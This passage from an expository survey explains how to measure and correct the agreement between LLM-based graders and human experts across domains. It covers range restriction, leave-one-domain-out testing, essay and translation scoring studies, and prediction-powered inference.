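*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides six more values. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 25 items from each of six benchmarks on three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). The researchers compared the models' average score with the students' average score, using the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation.

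On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for sentence similarity, 0.89 for moral choices and 0.86 for toxicity, but 0.58 for summaries, 0.57 for truthfulness and 0.52 for chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Over all 150 items together, agreement was 0.85, higher than the average of the six separate figures (0.72).

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale works best overall. The pooled figure was 0.81 on the 0–10 scale and 0.84 on the 0–100 scale, and the 0–5 scale's advantage over the 0–100 scale is tiny. With 25 items per benchmark, the lower figures for individual benchmarks have a standard error of about 0.14, and most differences between scales on a single benchmark are no larger than that.

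The same calculation can be made for each set of results:

| Grader and measure | Datasets | Mean | Standard deviation | Datasets needed for ±0.1 | 95% range for a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, kappa (Bavaresco and colleagues) | 17 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 43 | −0.42 to 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, correlation (Bavaresco and colleagues) | 15 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 20 | 0.04 to 0.97 |
| Panel of six models, intraclass correlation (Li and colleagues) | 6 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 16 | 0.21 to 1 |
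| Claude Opus 4.6, kappa (Norman and colleagues) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 22 | −0.37 to 1 |

The measures aren't interchangeable, and the last two rows come from very few datasets, but every row has a standard deviation of at least 0.18. Someone planning a study without better information could assume a standard deviation of about 0.2 and expect to need about 20 varied domains for a margin of ±0.1. The spread is likely to be smaller for a narrow use, as it was for the Brazilian essay prompts.

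### Does the subject matter, or the criterion?

Datasets differ in their subjects and in what raters have to judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. In one part of the study, three people and five models rated the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They used three criteria: task quality (whether the answer meets requirements that a reader can check), linguistic acceptability, and hallucinations (invented content).

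| Criterion | One model with one person | One person with another | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.42 | 0.47 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.21 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.24 | 0.36 | 66% |

These correlations compare individuals with individuals, which avoids the advantage a grader gets from being compared with a panel. If the researchers had compared only the models with the average of the three people, the models' correlation on task quality would have risen from 0.42 to 0.52, above the human figure.

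The ratio was between 85% and 92% for task quality in all three subjects, and between 49% and 66% for the other two criteria. It therefore varied more between criteria than between subjects, so a study that covered ten subjects but only one easily checked criterion could miss most of the variation.

The models also agreed with one another on linguistic acceptability and hallucinations about as well as people did, at around 0.35. Their agreement evidently reflected something other than what the human raters cared about, so adding models to a panel helps only up to a point. The researchers extrapolated that even an unlimited panel of such models would match the human ratings on these two criteria slightly less well than a single person does. On task quality, two models were enough to match the human ratings better than one person.

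This may not generalize to other criteria and subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they classed only one criterion as objective. They classed hallucinations as subjective, although a reader could presumably check for invented facts. The three subjects are also fairly similar, all involving everyday questions from one benchmark. Contract law and organic chemistry might differ more.

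Agreement also varies by subject when the type of judgment stays the same. In JUDGE-BENCH, people rated step-by-step reasoning on four kinds of problem. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings, measured by kappa, was 0.59 on maths word problems, 0.29 on two kinds of reading and inference problem, and 0.16 on questions requiring common sense.

A checkable criterion also doesn't guarantee high agreement, because the grader must be able to check it. Six of the 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, had a lower kappa on JudgeBench's objective labels than on MT-Bench's preferences. Claude Opus 4.6, however, agreed far more with the objective labels.

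The name of a criterion is a poor predictor of how well automated graders agree with humans. Li and colleagues classed toxicity as close to objective and found agreement of 0.86, while in JUDGE-BENCH toxicity and safety were among the properties with the lowest agreement. The two studies used different definitions, raters, examples and models. A builder should therefore treat each combination of subject and criterion as a separate domain, and sample both subjects and criteria.

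### Agreement depends on how much the items differ

The machine translation results in JUDGE-BENCH are hard to explain by subject or criterion, because GPT-4o's agreement with human ratings differed widely between datasets with the same task and languages. For English–German translations, its correlation with human ratings was 0.63 on a dataset from 2020 and 0.22 on one from 2023. For Chinese–English, it fell from 0.54 to 0.17. The correlations may have fallen because translation systems had become more alike in quality by 2023, though the way people rated the translations may also have changed.

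As with Bloom's transcripts, correlations fall when items are more alike, even if the grader's errors stay the same size. Psychologists call this range restriction. Suppose a grader's mark equals the expert's mark plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the experts' marks have a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is 10/√(10² + 5²), or 0.89. If the marks have a standard deviation of 5, it is 0.71, and at 2.5 it is 0.45.

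More generally, if the correlation is r in one set of items and the experts' marks vary u times as much in another, the correlation there will be

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

as long as the grader's errors stay the same size. A correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.55 when the marks vary half as much.

In Li and colleagues' results, the average gap between models and students on MT-Bench answers was 8.5% of the scale, the smallest for any of the six benchmarks, but the intraclass correlation was also the lowest, at 0.52. For sentence similarity, the gap was larger, at 10.2%, but the correlation was 0.91. The MT-Bench items must have had fairly similar scores, so small errors were enough to change their order. This makes the models a poor choice for deciding which MT-Bench answer is better, even though they are a good choice for scoring answers to within half a point.

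The opposite effect raised the pooled figure of 0.85, because the six benchmarks together had a much wider range of scores than most of them had separately. Bloom's pooled correlation over 12 behaviours has the same weakness.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) shows how much the choice of items can change a reliability coefficient. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. On 180 answers, 4.7% of the model's verdicts were wrong.

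Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Because a flawless grader would have scored about the same as the model, the coefficient does not measure how well the model grades.

In a simulation, Zhu kept the grader's error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in the share of points they covered. KR-20 rose from 0.01 for the most uniform set of answers to 0.68 for the most varied. With the most varied set, raising the error rate from zero to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04. KR-20 was also nearly the same for a grader with a 10% error rate on a moderately varied set (0.45) and one with a 20% error rate on a more varied set (0.46).

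KR-20 measures internal consistency, not agreement with experts, so the range from 0.01 to 0.68 can't be applied directly to the correlations in JUDGE-BENCH. But range restriction affects those correlations too, and some of their spread must come from how each dataset's builders chose items.

The wide prediction interval is still the right one if a new set of items differs from the old ones in as many ways as the JUDGE-BENCH datasets differ from one another. But someone who knows how much the expert marks vary in the new domain can use the formula above to remove part of the uncertainty. For this to work, validation studies would have to report the standard deviation of the expert marks, as Zhu recommends for reliability coefficients.

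### When faults are rare

For yes-or-no labels, the corresponding problem is prevalence, the share of items with a given label. A grader might catch 80% of faulty answers and pass 95% of sound ones. If half the answers are faulty, it agrees with experts 87.5% of the time and has a kappa of 0.75. If only 5% are faulty, agreement rises to 94% and kappa falls to 0.55. The grader's accuracy on each kind of answer is the same in both cases, but agreement makes it look better in the second case and kappa makes it look worse.

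*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) reports an extreme case in tests of grammar. These tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. Benchmark builders usually ask native speakers to check the pairs. Tang and Qu had three recent models check 348 English pairs, each already judged by about 20 people. For 19 of the pairs (5.5%), at most half the people chose the sentence that the builders intended to be acceptable.

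When the models had to pick the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, compared with 87% for a single person and 93% for a panel of five. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while one person caught 47%. A program that accepted every pair would also have agreed with people about 95% of the time, so the models' high agreement rate doesn't show that they could replace the panel.

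With only 19 faulty pairs, these shares are imprecise, and the researchers' planned comparison with a panel of three was inconclusive. When the models rated each sentence separately, they caught more of the faulty pairs (38% to 52%), but they also wrongly flagged many more sound ones, and agreement fell to between 81% and 90%.

Tang and Qu also showed that the graders tended to wrongly reject pairs that language models find harder. They ran ten smaller language models on the English pairs and on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Among the pairs that people accepted, the smaller models' accuracy was 19 percentage points lower on those that one of the graders rejected than on those it approved. Removing all the pairs that this grader rejected raised the smaller models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random left it unchanged. A Dutch replication, with the methods fixed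 in advance, also found that the rejected pairs were harder. Using the grader to clean up a benchmark would therefore make language models look better than they are.

A poor grader can also pass the alternative annotator test when most of the labels are the same. In the dataset of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on that aspect because it also gave the top score very often, even though its scores over all four aspects correlated at only 0.12 with the human scores. The better models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels in such cases.

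A study can avoid much of the problem by separately reporting the share of faulty items that the grader accepts and the share of sound items that it rejects. In Zhu's science answers, the model credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present, so it was clearly too lenient. The overall error rate of 4.7% does not show this. A user who knows roughly how common faults are in a new domain can combine the two rates to predict agreement there.

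That prediction still assumes that the grader detects faults equally well in both domains. In the grammar tests, faulty pairs were about as common in Quebec French (6.6%) as in English (5.5%). But when Gemini 3.8 Flash had to pick the better sentence, it detected 41% of the faulty pairs in French and 9% in English.

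## Tests on domains the grader was not validated on

Nobody could have predicted from the English pairs how Gemini 3.8 Flash would do on the French ones. To learn how a grader performs outside the domains used to develop it, researchers have to leave a domain out of development and then test the grader on it.

### Leaving one domain out

With k labelled domains, builders can do this k times:

1. They set one domain aside, with all its items and expert labels.
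2. They use the other k − 1 domains for every decision that depends on labels, such as training the grader, choosing a model or wording its instructions.
3. They run the finished grader on the domain they set aside and compute its agreement with the experts.
4. They repeat this until each domain has had its turn.

Leave-one-domain-out testing holds out one domain in each round, called a fold, so the grader's builders have no labels from the test domain. Someone who takes the grader into a new subject is in the same position. The more common procedure shuffles the items from all domains together before splitting them, so the grader is always tested on subjects for which its builders already had labels. A pooled score from that procedure supports a claim about new items from the same domains.

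Leaving out one domain at a time still produces only k results from k domains, so the earlier intervals and bounds apply in full. If anything, they are slightly optimistic because the folds overlap. With ten domains, any two folds share eight of their nine training domains. Each fold also tests a slightly different grader, and none tests the released one, which is trained on all ten domains and is probably a little better. If all ten domains are convenient ones, the design never tests the grader on any other kind.

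### Counselling conversations from three programmes

Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, applied the design to 195 role-played conversations from one German university. Medical students advised a patient worried about a tick bite in 57 of them and a parent hesitant about vaccinating a baby in 53. In the other 85, trainee teachers talked with a parent about school. The reference was one expert's overall rating of each conversation on a five-point scale.

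The grader first uses four judges, built from three small language models, to produce 26 scores from the transcript. Two judges rate general qualities such as clarity. The other two rate what the experts' own forms ask about, such as whether the student puts the patient's concerns into words. These forms are the Berlin Global Rating, which assesses medical conversations, and a checklist of empathic techniques. None of the judges is given an expert rating. A regression trained on expert ratings then combines the 26 scores with 28 mostly nonverbal measures, such as pitch and smiling, to predict an overall rating.

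The researchers trained the regression on two programmes and tested it on the third. For comparison, they also trained it on four-fifths of a programme's own conversations and tested it on the remaining fifth. These are the Spearman correlations with the experts:

| Grader and training data | Tick bites | Vaccination | Parent–teacher | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, other two programmes | 0.485 | 0.517 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
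| Full system, same programme | 0.348 | 0.380 | 0.533 | 0.420 |
| Transcript judges only, other two programmes | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.597 | 0.523 |
| Transcript judges only, same programme | 0.415 | 0.423 | 0.559 | 0.466 |

The grader unexpectedly did better on programmes it had not been trained on than on those it had. This is partly because two other programmes provide more training data than four-fifths of the same one. With equal amounts of data, the full system's average on unfamiliar programmes fell from 0.533 to 0.506, still well above its average of 0.420 on familiar ones.

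The method of calculation explains more of the gap. The same-programme figures combine predictions from five separately trained regressions, and small differences in level between them can lower the overall correlation. When Hallmen and André scored both versions on identical fifths of the data, the advantage of the version trained on other programmes shrank from 0.113 to 0.065 for the full system and from 0.057 to 0.006 for the transcript judges alone. The rest seems to come mostly from the nonverbal measures, which predict little and add noise when there are only about 50 conversations to learn from. I would therefore conclude that the transcript judges did no worse when moved to another programme, but not that other programmes' data are better than one's own.

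Random splits within a programme can also make a grader look better than it is, because the same actor may appear in both training and test conversations. When the researchers kept each actor's conversations together, the full system's same-programme correlation for vaccination dropped from 0.380 to 0.205.

A correlation of 0.53 is respectable for this task. The researchers estimate from the agreement between experts that even a perfect grader would reach only about 0.73 on the parent–teacher conversations and about 0.9 on the medical ones. The grader also matched the experts better than the people playing the patients did (0.33 and 0.47 in the two medical programmes). But its predictions bunch in the middle of the scale. They averaged 3.28 for conversations that experts rated 2 and 3.94 for those rated 5, and the weighted kappa was only 0.33. A teacher could use the grader to decide which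 conversations to review first, but its scores are not accurate enough to use as marks.

### What three folds can show

The researchers calculated the published 95% interval for the full system's advantage, 0.067 to 0.157, by resampling conversations while keeping the three programmes fixed. If we treat the programmes as a sample, the advantage is 0.11 ± 0.10, which barely excludes zero. On the identical fifths, it is 0.06 ± 0.09, which includes zero.

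The average correlation is also 0.53 ± 0.14, and the 95% prediction interval for the measured correlation in a fourth programme runs from 0.24 to 0.82. The three results have a standard deviation of 0.06, which is less than the 0.09 or so expected from sampling error alone with so few conversations, so there is no sign that the grader's true agreement varies between programmes. But three results are compatible with any between-domain spread τ from zero to about 0.35. Even if a team had set a standard and the grader had met it in all three programmes, the all-pass bound would still allow it to fail in up to 63% of others.

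The three programmes also share a university, a language and a role-play format, and their rating forms cover similar techniques. Similarity of subject, at least, doesn't seem to have helped prediction much. A regression trained only on parent–teacher conversations predicted the medical ratings as well as one trained on the other medical programme (0.49 against 0.49 for tick bites, and 0.51 against 0.47 for vaccination), although the parent–teacher regression had more conversations to learn from.

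Three folds are enough to show that a grader can work on a programme that supplied no labels, and they would also have exposed a grader that regularly fails badly on new programmes. They are too few to show that a grader will transfer reliably, and Hallmen and André say that transfer to a fourth domain is untested.

### A change of author

A grader can also be used outside the domain it was validated on even when the subject stays the same. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of German law exams that uses GPT-5.4-mini to mark answers out of 100. Its validation study used three answers to each of 15 exam tasks: one written by a person working unaided, one by a person working with AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each answer without knowing who had written it. The person who had set the task also marked each answer, as a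 single-expert reference.

The researchers then applied the alternative annotator test, which a grader passes if it can replace at least half of the reviewers (a winning rate of at least 0.5).

| GPT-5.4-mini as grader | 30 human-written answers | 15 model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Winning rate, with the other reviewers as reference | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Winning rate, with the task's author as reference | 0.60 | 0.00 |
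| Correlation with the reviewers' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The tasks, marking scheme and reviewers were the same in both columns. The only difference was who wrote the answers, and even that was partial because AI helped write half of the "human-written" ones.

The difference between 0.60 and 0.00 is less decisive than it looks because, with five reviewers, it means three wins against none. The 95% interval for the 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. There were also half as many model-written answers, about nine per reviewer, so a statistically significant win required the grader to come closer to the reference than the reviewer did on roughly seven of the nine.

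When the task's author was the reference, the grader was at least as close as the reviewer on an average of 47% of model-written answers. That is nearly even and well within the test's margin of 0.2, so the grader may have failed this test mainly because the sample was small. When the other reviewers were the reference, the share fell from 62% on human-written answers to 41% on model-written ones. This is better evidence of a real decline, because a smaller sample makes the share less precise but doesn't tend to lower it.

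Results for other graders support the idea that it matters who wrote the answer. Nagl and colleagues found that the winning rate dropped for all six models they tried. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked human-written answers 6.8 points higher than the reviewers did, and model-written answers 18.2 points higher. The difference between those two figures is about three times its standard error. GPT-5.4-mini's average marks were within half a point of the reviewers' for both kinds of author, so its errors on individual answers largely cancelled out.

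The similar pattern in JUDGE-BENCH came from comparing different datasets, a problem the legal study avoids. Authorship matters in practice in the legal study because nearly everything the benchmark's grader marks comes from a language model. The ranking of the 12 systems changed little when other models did the grading (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97). This is reassuring about the order of the systems, although graders can agree because they share an error.

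As they do with subjects, builders can leave out all the answers from one AI system, tune the grader on the rest, and test it on the answers they left out.

### Essays on unseen questions

Essay scoring has a longer record of such tests. Two things from 2012 shaped it. One was a public competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which released student essays on eight questions with human scores. The other was a set of guidelines, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). Testing companies took three thresholds from it:

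- The weighted kappa or correlation between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70, which means that the automated scores account for roughly half the variance in human scores.
- Agreement between the automated grader and a human should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The average automated and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

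All three measure agreement on the essays that were scored. Williamson and colleagues also said a scoring system needs evidence that it generalizes across tasks and test forms, but they gave no comparable number for it.

Researchers at the testing company ETS have since proposed another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, define it as

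1 − E[(M − T)²] / var(T),

where M is the automated score and T is the average score that an essay would get from many human raters. Unlike kappa, it doesn't penalize a grader for noise in the human ratings. The two can disagree badly. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which weighted kappa was an excellent 0.86 and the new measure was only 0.25. The new measure is still subject to range restriction, though, so a threshold on it would be no easier to carry from one question to another.

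The ASAP essays became the standard dataset for leave-one-domain-out tests, with each question as a domain. *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* (2020) trained a grader on seven questions and tested it on the eighth, and noted that an earlier system had performed poorly without any essays on the target question. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) found that the best grader trained on the target question still beat the best one trained on other questions by 9% in weighted kappa. On unseen questions, a simple statistical model did better than neural networks, apparently because the networks had fitted the training questions too closely.

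*Prompt- and Trait Relation-aware Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring* (2023) and *Activations as Features* (2025) also use the same eight questions. These questions are still formally held out, but after so many years researchers know which methods did well on them and build on those methods, so the field as a whole has been tuning on its test domains.

*ICLE++* (2026) doubts that it makes sense to train a grader on one type of ASAP essay and test it on another, because ASAP mixes persuasive, narrative and source-based essays with different scoring rules. It offers a collection of only persuasive essays, which is a better test for a grader that will score only that type. But a school that wants one grader for all its writing assignments needs to test it on a mixture, even though the scoring rules differ.

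The largest recent test is Gayed (2026), *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. It used a Gemma 3 language model fine-tuned (trained further) on 480 essays from the TOEFL English test, which answered two questions. The model then scored 12,100 TOEFL essays on eight other questions, and its weighted kappa ranged only from 0.677 to 0.730 across those questions. The 95% prediction interval for a ninth question is about 0.65 to 0.75, far narrower than any interval from the comparisons over many datasets. As with the Brazilian essays, the questions all came from one exam with one scoring guide.

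Kappa is just below the 0.70 threshold on four of the eight questions and just above it on the other four. These kappas measure agreement on three broad bands (low, medium and high) because the public data contain no finer human scores, so they are hard to compare with the 0.828 that the model achieved on new essays about its two training questions.

The results are less reassuring when the same essays are sorted by the writer's first language. Kappa ranged from 0.53 for German speakers to 0.71 for Turkish speakers. Range restriction explains some of this difference, because hardly any of the German speakers' essays were in the low band. But among essays that the human raters put in the low band, the model put 52% of those by speakers of European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

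Gayed points out that the bands are coarse, so the European writers may have been nearer the top of their bands. If the difference is a bias, leaving out one question at a time would not have revealed it, because every question has answers from writers in all eleven language groups.

### Translation metrics on medical texts

Translation researchers grade machine translations with programs called metrics. The oldest, such as BLEU, count words or word sequences that match a human translation. Newer ones, such as COMET, are language models fine-tuned on human quality ratings, most of which come from WMT, an annual competition. In 2022, the WMT organizers described these trained metrics as "robust to different domains".

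*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim on biomedical texts. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 judgments of translations in 11 language directions. A metric's correlation with these judgments also depends on the mix of translations, so the researchers measured each metric's lead over the word-matching metrics. The trained metrics had a much smaller lead on biomedical texts than on the competition's own texts, and some did worse than the word-matching metrics. Metrics that used a language model without training it on quality ratings kept their lead.

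Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes word matching works equally well in both domains, which may not be true, and that it covers only one unseen domain. They also found that COMET was still the best metric on biomedical texts in absolute terms, so its loss of accuracy was no reason to go back to BLEU. COMET had evidently lacked examples to learn from, since adding 1,000 biomedical judgments to its training raised its correlation there from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

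Later work found similar weaknesses. *SSA-COMET* (2025) cites several studies in which metrics did poorly on African languages with little training data. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that in the 2025 competition, large language models did well at comparing whole translation systems, while older metrics that use a human translation as reference were better on individual passages. Handling many different languages remained a major challenge for all of them.

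### Do prompted graders escape the problem?

Most automated graders today use written instructions and are not trained on expert scores, so they can't overfit a training domain as COMET did. One might therefore hope that they perform equally well in every domain.

The counselling study gives some support to this hope. Its judges were given only instructions, and a regression fitted to weight their scores in one programme also worked in the others. Asking a judge about the techniques on the experts' forms, instead of general qualities, raised its average correlation in unseen programmes from 0.32 to 0.42.

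*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compares a prompted judge with XCOMET, a trained metric, on translations tailored to a particular audience. The two disagreed in about 10% of cases on formal texts such as how-to guides, but in 21% to 50% on conversations and social media posts. In the examples the researchers examined, XCOMET tended to give lower scores to translations that were better but less formal. They note that some of the human reference translations were rather formal, which may have contributed to this.

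There is at least as much evidence that prompted graders also do worse in new domains. In the biomedical test, prompted metrics also lost a large part of their lead. They ran on commercial models with undisclosed training data, so outsiders don't know whether the models had seen the competition's texts. The African-language studies cited in *SSA-COMET* found poor results for both prompted and trained metrics. All six graders in the legal study were prompted, and all did worse on model-written answers.

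Training a grader doesn't always make it unreliable on new questions. Gayed's fine-tuned model performed consistently across eight unseen questions, with an overall kappa of 0.70. GPT-3, given only instructions, reached 0.39 on the same essays, but it is so old that the gap is weak evidence about current models.

The data that builders look at while writing a grader's prompt also act as a kind of training domain. Hallmen and André compared several wordings on 30 conversations, ten from each of the three programmes. On those 30, telling a judge to use the whole scale raised the correlation between its coherence scores and the expert ratings from 0.35 to 0.53. On all 195 conversations, the same instruction raised the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.39, and it made the paraphrasing score slightly worse. Because the 30 conversations came from all three programmes, no held-out programme was completely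 untouched, but such a small gain on the full set can't have helped the final result much.

A builder who has chosen a model and fixed its instructions doesn't need to repeat that work k times. Every domain whose labels played no part in those choices is a held-out domain, and the same grader can be run on all of them. This takes less computing and makes the results easier to interpret, because they all describe the grader that people will use. Experts still have to label items in each of those domains.

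## Collecting expert labels in each new domain

If experts have to label items in every held-out domain, they could instead label items in the domain where someone wants to use the grader. Researchers can then correct the grader's average there, as Kim recommends, without assuming that the grader works as well there as it did elsewhere.

### Correcting the average

Suppose a university wants to know the average mark its experts would give to 2,000 exam answers in a subject that is new to the grader. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that works as follows:

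1. The grader marks all 2,000 answers. Its average mark is 74.
2. The researchers pick 65 answers at random, and experts mark them.
3. On those 65 answers, the grader's average is 75 and the experts' is 69, so the grader is about six points too generous.
4. The researchers subtract the six points from 74 and get 68.

The estimate is one point below the experts' average because the grader gave the 65 sampled answers slightly higher marks than it gave the full set on average. The sample was probably a little better than the rest, and the estimate uses the grader's marks to correct for that.

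With n expert labels and N grader scores, the 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(s²_gap/n + s²_grader/N),

where s_gap is the standard deviation of the gaps between grader and expert, and s_grader is that of the grader's marks. Since N is large, the first term matters most. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long known the formula for the average as the difference estimator.

The 65 answers are a random sample, so their average gap is an unbiased estimate of the average gap in the whole pile, whatever causes the gap. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) confirms that, for pass-or-fail labels, the estimate is unbiased with any number of labels. A poor grader widens the margin, and the researchers will see this because they calculate the margin from labels in the new domain.

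A non-random sample doesn't have this protection. Suppose the grader is 3 points too generous on three-quarters of the answers and 15 points too generous on the hardest quarter, so it is 6 points too generous on average. If the experts skip the hard answers, they will find a gap of only 3 points and estimate the average as 71 instead of 68. Labelling more of the easy answers won't correct this error.

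The correction is needed even when agreement is high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that ran significance tests on uncorrected grader scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". With many items, even a small bias can cause a false positive. For example, if a grader adds two points for one system's style and marks 1,000 answers from each of two equally good systems, and the marks have a standard deviation of 12, the systems' mean marks will differ by almost four standard errors.

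### The doubly robust estimator

Kim proposes a similar correction from the statistics of missing data, in which the expert marks that nobody collected count as missing. The estimate of the average is

(1/N) × Σ [m_i + (δ_i/π_i)(y_i − m_i)].

Here m_i is a prediction of the expert's mark for answer i, based on the grader's score, and y_i is the expert's actual mark. δ_i is 1 if an expert marked the answer and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability that the researchers would select it for expert marking. Every answer contributes its predicted mark. An answer with an expert mark also contributes its prediction error, multiplied by 1/π_i because it also represents answers that no expert marked. If the researchers select one answer in ten, each error counts ten times.

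Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are correct. In most missing-data problems both are guesses, but here the researchers choose the probabilities themselves, so the estimate is valid even if the grader predicts the experts' marks badly. They can also choose different probabilities for different kinds of work.

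### How many labels it takes

Kim's sample-size formula shows how much the grader's scores are worth. Let n* be the number of expert labels that would give the desired precision without a grader, R² the squared correlation between predicted and actual expert marks, and π the share of items that experts label. Then

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − R²)].

The expression in square brackets has to equal 10 for 2,000 grader scores with an R² of 0.7 to give the same precision as 200 expert labels. Then (1 − π)/π is 30 and π, the share of items that experts label, is 1/31, so experts have to label about 65 of the 2,000 items.

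Before anyone has labelled items in the new domain, researchers usually take the R² from another domain. If that value is wrong, the estimate remains unbiased but is less precise. The table assumes that the researchers planned for an R² of 0.7 and that expert marks have a standard deviation of 12 points.

| Actual R² | What 65 labels are worth | 95% margin (points) | Labels needed to match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
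| 0.7 | 200 | ±1.7 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 125 | ±2.1 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 91 | ±2.5 | 145 |
| 0.1 | 71 | ±2.8 | 182 |
| 0 | 65 | ±2.9 | 200 |

With an R² of 0.3, the 65 labels give only about as much precision as 91 labels would. The university's margin of error is ±2.5 points instead of ±1.7, which is disappointing but much less serious than an undetected error of six points. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R², because a small or unrepresentative pilot study can overstate it.

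These figures assume that the researchers fit the prediction to the new labels. If they use the grader's raw marks instead, and those marks vary as much as the experts', the 65 labels are worth only about 70 at an R² of 0.3. At 0.1 they are worth about 48, fewer than if the researchers had ignored the grader. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) solves this by using the data to estimate a weight between zero and one for the grader's scores. In the exam example, a weight of zero gives an estimate of 69 and a weight of one gives 68. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that this method is "essentially never worse" than using the expert labels alone.

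However many grader scores are added, the study still needs at least n*(1 − R²) expert labels. In the example that minimum is 60, so even millions of grader scores would save only five more labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) also finds that a grader reduces the number of expert labels needed by a share of about R². It shows that, when estimating an average, this is roughly the most any unbiased method can save in large samples.

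An R² of 0.7 may be unattainable when the AI system being graded is as capable as the grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a corrected grader can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5.

Kim considers even a grader with a modest R² useful, since it saves some labels. Arawjo suggests using one only if R² is at least 0.4, and regards anything below 0.2 as too poor. They disagree less than it seems, because at an R² of 0.2 the grader saves at most a fifth of the labels, and with a small sample the uncertainty in the weight can cancel much of that saving. Arawjo's software also does not report results from fewer than 15 expert labels, a cutoff that he says his simulations only loosely support.

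### Why a borrowed R² may be wrong

R² can change from one domain to another even if the grader makes the same kinds of errors. Chen, Guo and Li show how to calculate it for yes-or-no labels from the share of faulty items and the grader's accuracy on faulty and sound items. The grader described earlier, which catches 80% of faulty answers and passes 95% of sound ones, has an R² of 0.58 in a domain where half the answers are faulty and 0.33 in a domain where 5% are. It would therefore save 58% of the expert labels in the first domain and 33% in the second.

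Range restriction has the same effect on numeric marks. An R² of 0.7 falls to 0.3 if the variance of expert marks in the new domain is a little less than half what it was before. This drop is harmless, because when marks vary less, fewer labels give the same margin in points. R² also falls if the grader makes larger errors in the new domain, and then the university does need more labels.

### Dividing labels between kinds of work

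Kim suggests labelling different kinds of work at different rates, because agreement varied so much between the dimensions of empathy that Kumar and colleagues studied. In Kim's example, the grader scores 500 items of each of two kinds, with an R² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Matching the precision of 200 expert labels then takes at least 94 labels, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. If expert marks vary equally in both kinds, the best labelling rate is proportional to √(1 − R²), so it is nearly twice as high for the second kind.

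Labelling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101 labels, so dividing them well saves only seven. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when the R² values were 0.8 and 0.1, but only about 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing the labels badly can waste many more. A design with 150 labels of the first kind and 45 of the second, 195 in total, is no more precise than the one with 94.

These savings depend on knowing each R² in advance. Researchers could label a few items of each kind before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget, but the later selection would then depend on the earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work applying these corrections to AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling plan. A study that chooses items as it goes should use one of the existing methods for adaptive sampling. For a saving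 of 2%, labeling every kind of item at the same rate would be simpler.

### Measuring agreement in the new domain

The same random labels also show how closely the grader agrees with experts in the new domain. If it agrees on 80% of 65 items, the 95% interval is about ±10 points. The ten-domain study described earlier gave a range of ±21 points for an eleventh domain.

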